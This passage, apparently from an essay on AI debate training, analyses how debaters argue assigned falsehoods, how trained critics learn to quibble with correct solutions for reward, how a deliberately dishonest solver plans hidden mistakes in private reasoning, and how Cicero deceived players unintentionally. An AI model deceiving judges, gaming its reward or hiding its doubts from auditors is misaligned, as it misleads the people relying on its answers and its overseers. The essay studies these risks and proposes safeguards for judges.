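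Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more mental effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, though they doubt that this carries over to AI. The judge's own opinions offer a simpler explanation. Suppose the judge sticks to its prior view in 85% of its verdicts, in line with its measured consistency, and that a debater shares that view on 90% of questions. Even if the debater argues equally well for both sides, it will win

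0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.78

of the debates in which it defends its own belief, and only 22% of the others. Weaker arguments could then win because the judge already agreed with them, which would fit both results. The difference in quality could also come from the answers, since someone defending an unpopular answer has more explaining to do.

The experiment is therefore only modest evidence for Carro and colleagues' interpretation that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A better test would use questions on which the debater and the judge disagree, so that a debater arguing for its own belief has to overcome the judge's. It would also train the debaters, since these models had no practice and people find lying easier with repetition.

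### Does dishonesty spread beyond the debate?

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared a model's honesty in ordinary conversation before and after debate training. Kenton and colleagues list the effect of debate on deception, flattery and scheming as future work. The indirect evidence is mixed.

Cicero, an AI that Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy, shows that competitive settings can lead to deception that developers did not intend. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes how Cicero's developers excluded deceptive training data and wanted its messages to be largely honest and helpful. It deceived other players anyway, because a player who reveals a planned attack does worse. The paper concludes that its own scheme for classifying such research would not have flagged Cicero in advance, since deception was neither the goal nor an expected result.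 An ethics review that looked only at a debate's instructions could likewise miss deception that nobody intended or expected.

But debate training also reduced reward hacking in mathematics, and reward hacking seems to be bad for honesty more generally. Kenton and colleagues cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that reward hacking led to broader misalignment, and Wen and colleagues (2025), who found that ordinary training on human feedback rewarded convincing but false answers. Kenton and colleagues also describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which debate training made solvers more accurate while critics learned to win with spurious objections. The same training run can therefore make a model more honest as a solver but less honest as a critic.

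A proper test should compare debate training with other training as well as with the starting model. Suppose a model makes statements that it internally represents as false in 4% of ordinary conversations before training, 6% after debate training, and 9% after training with the same judge and no critic. Debate training would have made the model less honest, but by less than the likely alternative would have. Whether that is acceptable depends on the reader's moral standards.

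A developer can also train the solver and the critic as separate models and discard the critic afterward. The Google DeepMind team trained a single model in both roles, so any bad habits it learned as critic would also be in the model that later answers users. Kenton and colleagues note that using separate models would double the memory required.

### Letting the debater choose its side

A debater that chooses its own side doesn't have to argue against its belief, but it may do so anyway to suit the judge, as the models in the 2025 study often did. The two OpenAI models switched to the judge's side more often in debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so more often in consultancy, where no opponent could expose them. Free choice therefore avoids insincere argument only if the debater can't find out what the judge thinks. In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues recorded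 the judges' beliefs but kept them from the debaters.

Honest debaters may also agree with each other. The same 2026 study required each debater to stick to a general line of reasoning that matched its assigned claim, true or false, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift toward one position and express it in different words. An experimenter who needs two sides may have to make one debater defend a falsehood. A developer who needs only an answer could treat the agreement as a result, though two copies of a model will also agree on their shared mistakes.

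### A critic with permission to agree

Solver-and-critic designs assign no false answer, but the critic has a similar problem when the solution is correct. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues compared two instructions for it:

| | Honest broker | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Overall task | Help the judge reach the right conclusion | Give the strongest evidence against the solution |
| If the critic finds an error | Explain the one error that changes the answer | The same |
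| If it finds none | Confirm that the solution has no material flaws | Never suggest the solution is correct, and point to the part that most needs checking |
| Behaviour after training | Rarely agrees, and quibbles over wording | The same |

The honest broker's instructions began by stating that its "primary duty is to the truth", and described misleading the judge as a direct failure. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct. By the end it rarely did, and it had learned to complain about ambiguities such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

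The reason is the critic's reward, which is never higher for honestly confirming a correct solution than for quibbling with it, whatever the instructions are. If the critic confirms the solution and all eight of the judge's votes accept it, the critic gets 0. If it raises a quibble that turns one vote against the solution, it gets 1/8.

Only one of the four debate runs used the attacker's instructions, and the published accuracy figures combine all four. The finding that both sets of instructions led to the same behaviour is therefore based on reading the transcripts, and a small difference in accuracy could have gone unnoticed.

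The attacker's instructions may be more honest than the honest broker's. They tell the critic to keep quiet about a correct solution, but they don't require it to invent an error, and the reason they give, that the critic may have missed something, is sensible. A critic that follows them behaves roughly as described, whereas the trained honest broker doesn't carry out its duties, despite its reassuring title.

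Another problem is that the judge's instructions describe the critic as "instructed to find flaws, even if the solution is correct". The honest broker was given no such instruction, although the phrase describes well what it had learned to do. With an AI judge, this mismatch matters only for accuracy, but a human judge should know both what the debaters were instructed to do and what training rewarded them for.

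Changing the reward is more promising than changing the instructions, although it may weaken the debate. Allowing a draw, for instance, would let a critic gain by agreeing. In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that debates with draws did no better than the judge alone, and perhaps worse. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' study could agree without losing, but nobody had trained them under that reward, so it is not known whether they would have stayed honest after such training.

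Adding a rebuttal means the solver may again have to argue for an answer it thinks is false. In that turn, the solver is told to try its hardest to argue against the critique, and the judge is told that the solver has to defend its answer even if it is wrong. A solver that realises the critic is right has no permission to admit it. Offering part of the reward for withdrawing an answer would give the solver a reason to concede, but the developer would have to set that part low enough that solvers didn't withdraw correct answers.

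### Private reasoning

In the August 2026 study, both debaters reasoned before each turn in a private section that neither the judge nor the opponent could read. A critic could conclude there that a solution was correct and then attack it anyway. The deliberately dishonest solver was instructed to use this section to solve the problem properly and then plan where to hide a mistake. Early in training, it sometimes revealed its role by mentioning that it was supposed to give a wrong answer.

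Many people would object to a witness who privately notes that their own testimony is false. In a debate, the simplest remedy is to show the judge the debater's private reasoning, but the judge's vote would then reward reasoning that looks sincere, and the debater would in effect get a second speech. Something like this happened in the runs without a critic, on the problem about the secretary's letters. The solver's visible answer contained what looked like private thoughts, including "Confident. I'm right" and "Easy win". The judge read these along with the rest of the answer, which was wrong, and accepted it.

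The developer could instead give the private reasoning to an auditor whose findings don't affect the debater's reward. The auditor could count how often debaters attack answers they have just confirmed in private, and the developer could publish the number. If the developer used the findings to penalise debaters, training might teach them to hide their doubts from the auditor too. Reasoning that contains no doubts doesn't prove honesty, since a model may not write down everything that influences its answer.

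For the transplant debate, the hospital could publish an audit summary with the transcript. Patients who think assigned sides are acceptable could still object if a debater had privately worked out that a survival figure was wrong and cited it anyway.

### What developers owe to human judges

A human judge in an AI debate may hear a losing side that has been trained for months to change people's minds. Experimenters already have some obligations to judges as research participants. According to *Bending Our Ethics Code*, psychologists agree at minimum that researchers should deceive participants only as a last resort, when there is no other defensible way to study the question. A debate experiment can usually meet this standard, because the researchers can tell judges that one side is false without revealing which. But some judges will believe the false argument, even though they only agreed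 to hear it.

In the 2026 study of little-known technologies, few debate judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one, whereas consultancy made judges more confident but no more accurate. By this measure, having an opponent protects judges from being misled, as well as protecting the verdict from error.

Once the judge has voted, a researcher with an answer key can correct any false belief by revealing the right answer. The correction should cover more than the disputed claim, because the false side in that study told a consistent false story about the whole technology. A judge who learns only that the United States did ban supersonic passenger flights may still believe other parts of the story. A mistaken belief about supersonic aircraft is harmless to most people, but a mistaken belief about a disease may not be, and Rahman and colleagues had AI debaters argue for false claims about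 COVID-19 in front of people who already distrusted vaccines.

People who judge debates as a job would need stronger protection, because they might read thousands. They should know before they start that training rewards the debaters for persuading them, and they should be free to stop without losing pay for work already done. Every few months, the developer could also ask for their views on subjects outside the debates, to see whether those views are shifting. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, manipulative rhetoric shifted verdicts after a single reading, and nobody has measured the effect of a year of exposure. AI judges would spare people this exposure, but in the 2026 study the human judges corrected their mistakes most reliably.

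In the transplant debate, no one can tell the judge afterwards which side was right, but the developer can disclose which side it assigned to each model, what each model answered before the debate, and which factual claims later turned out to be false. If one of those false claims influenced the judge, the judge should have a chance to revise the verdict.
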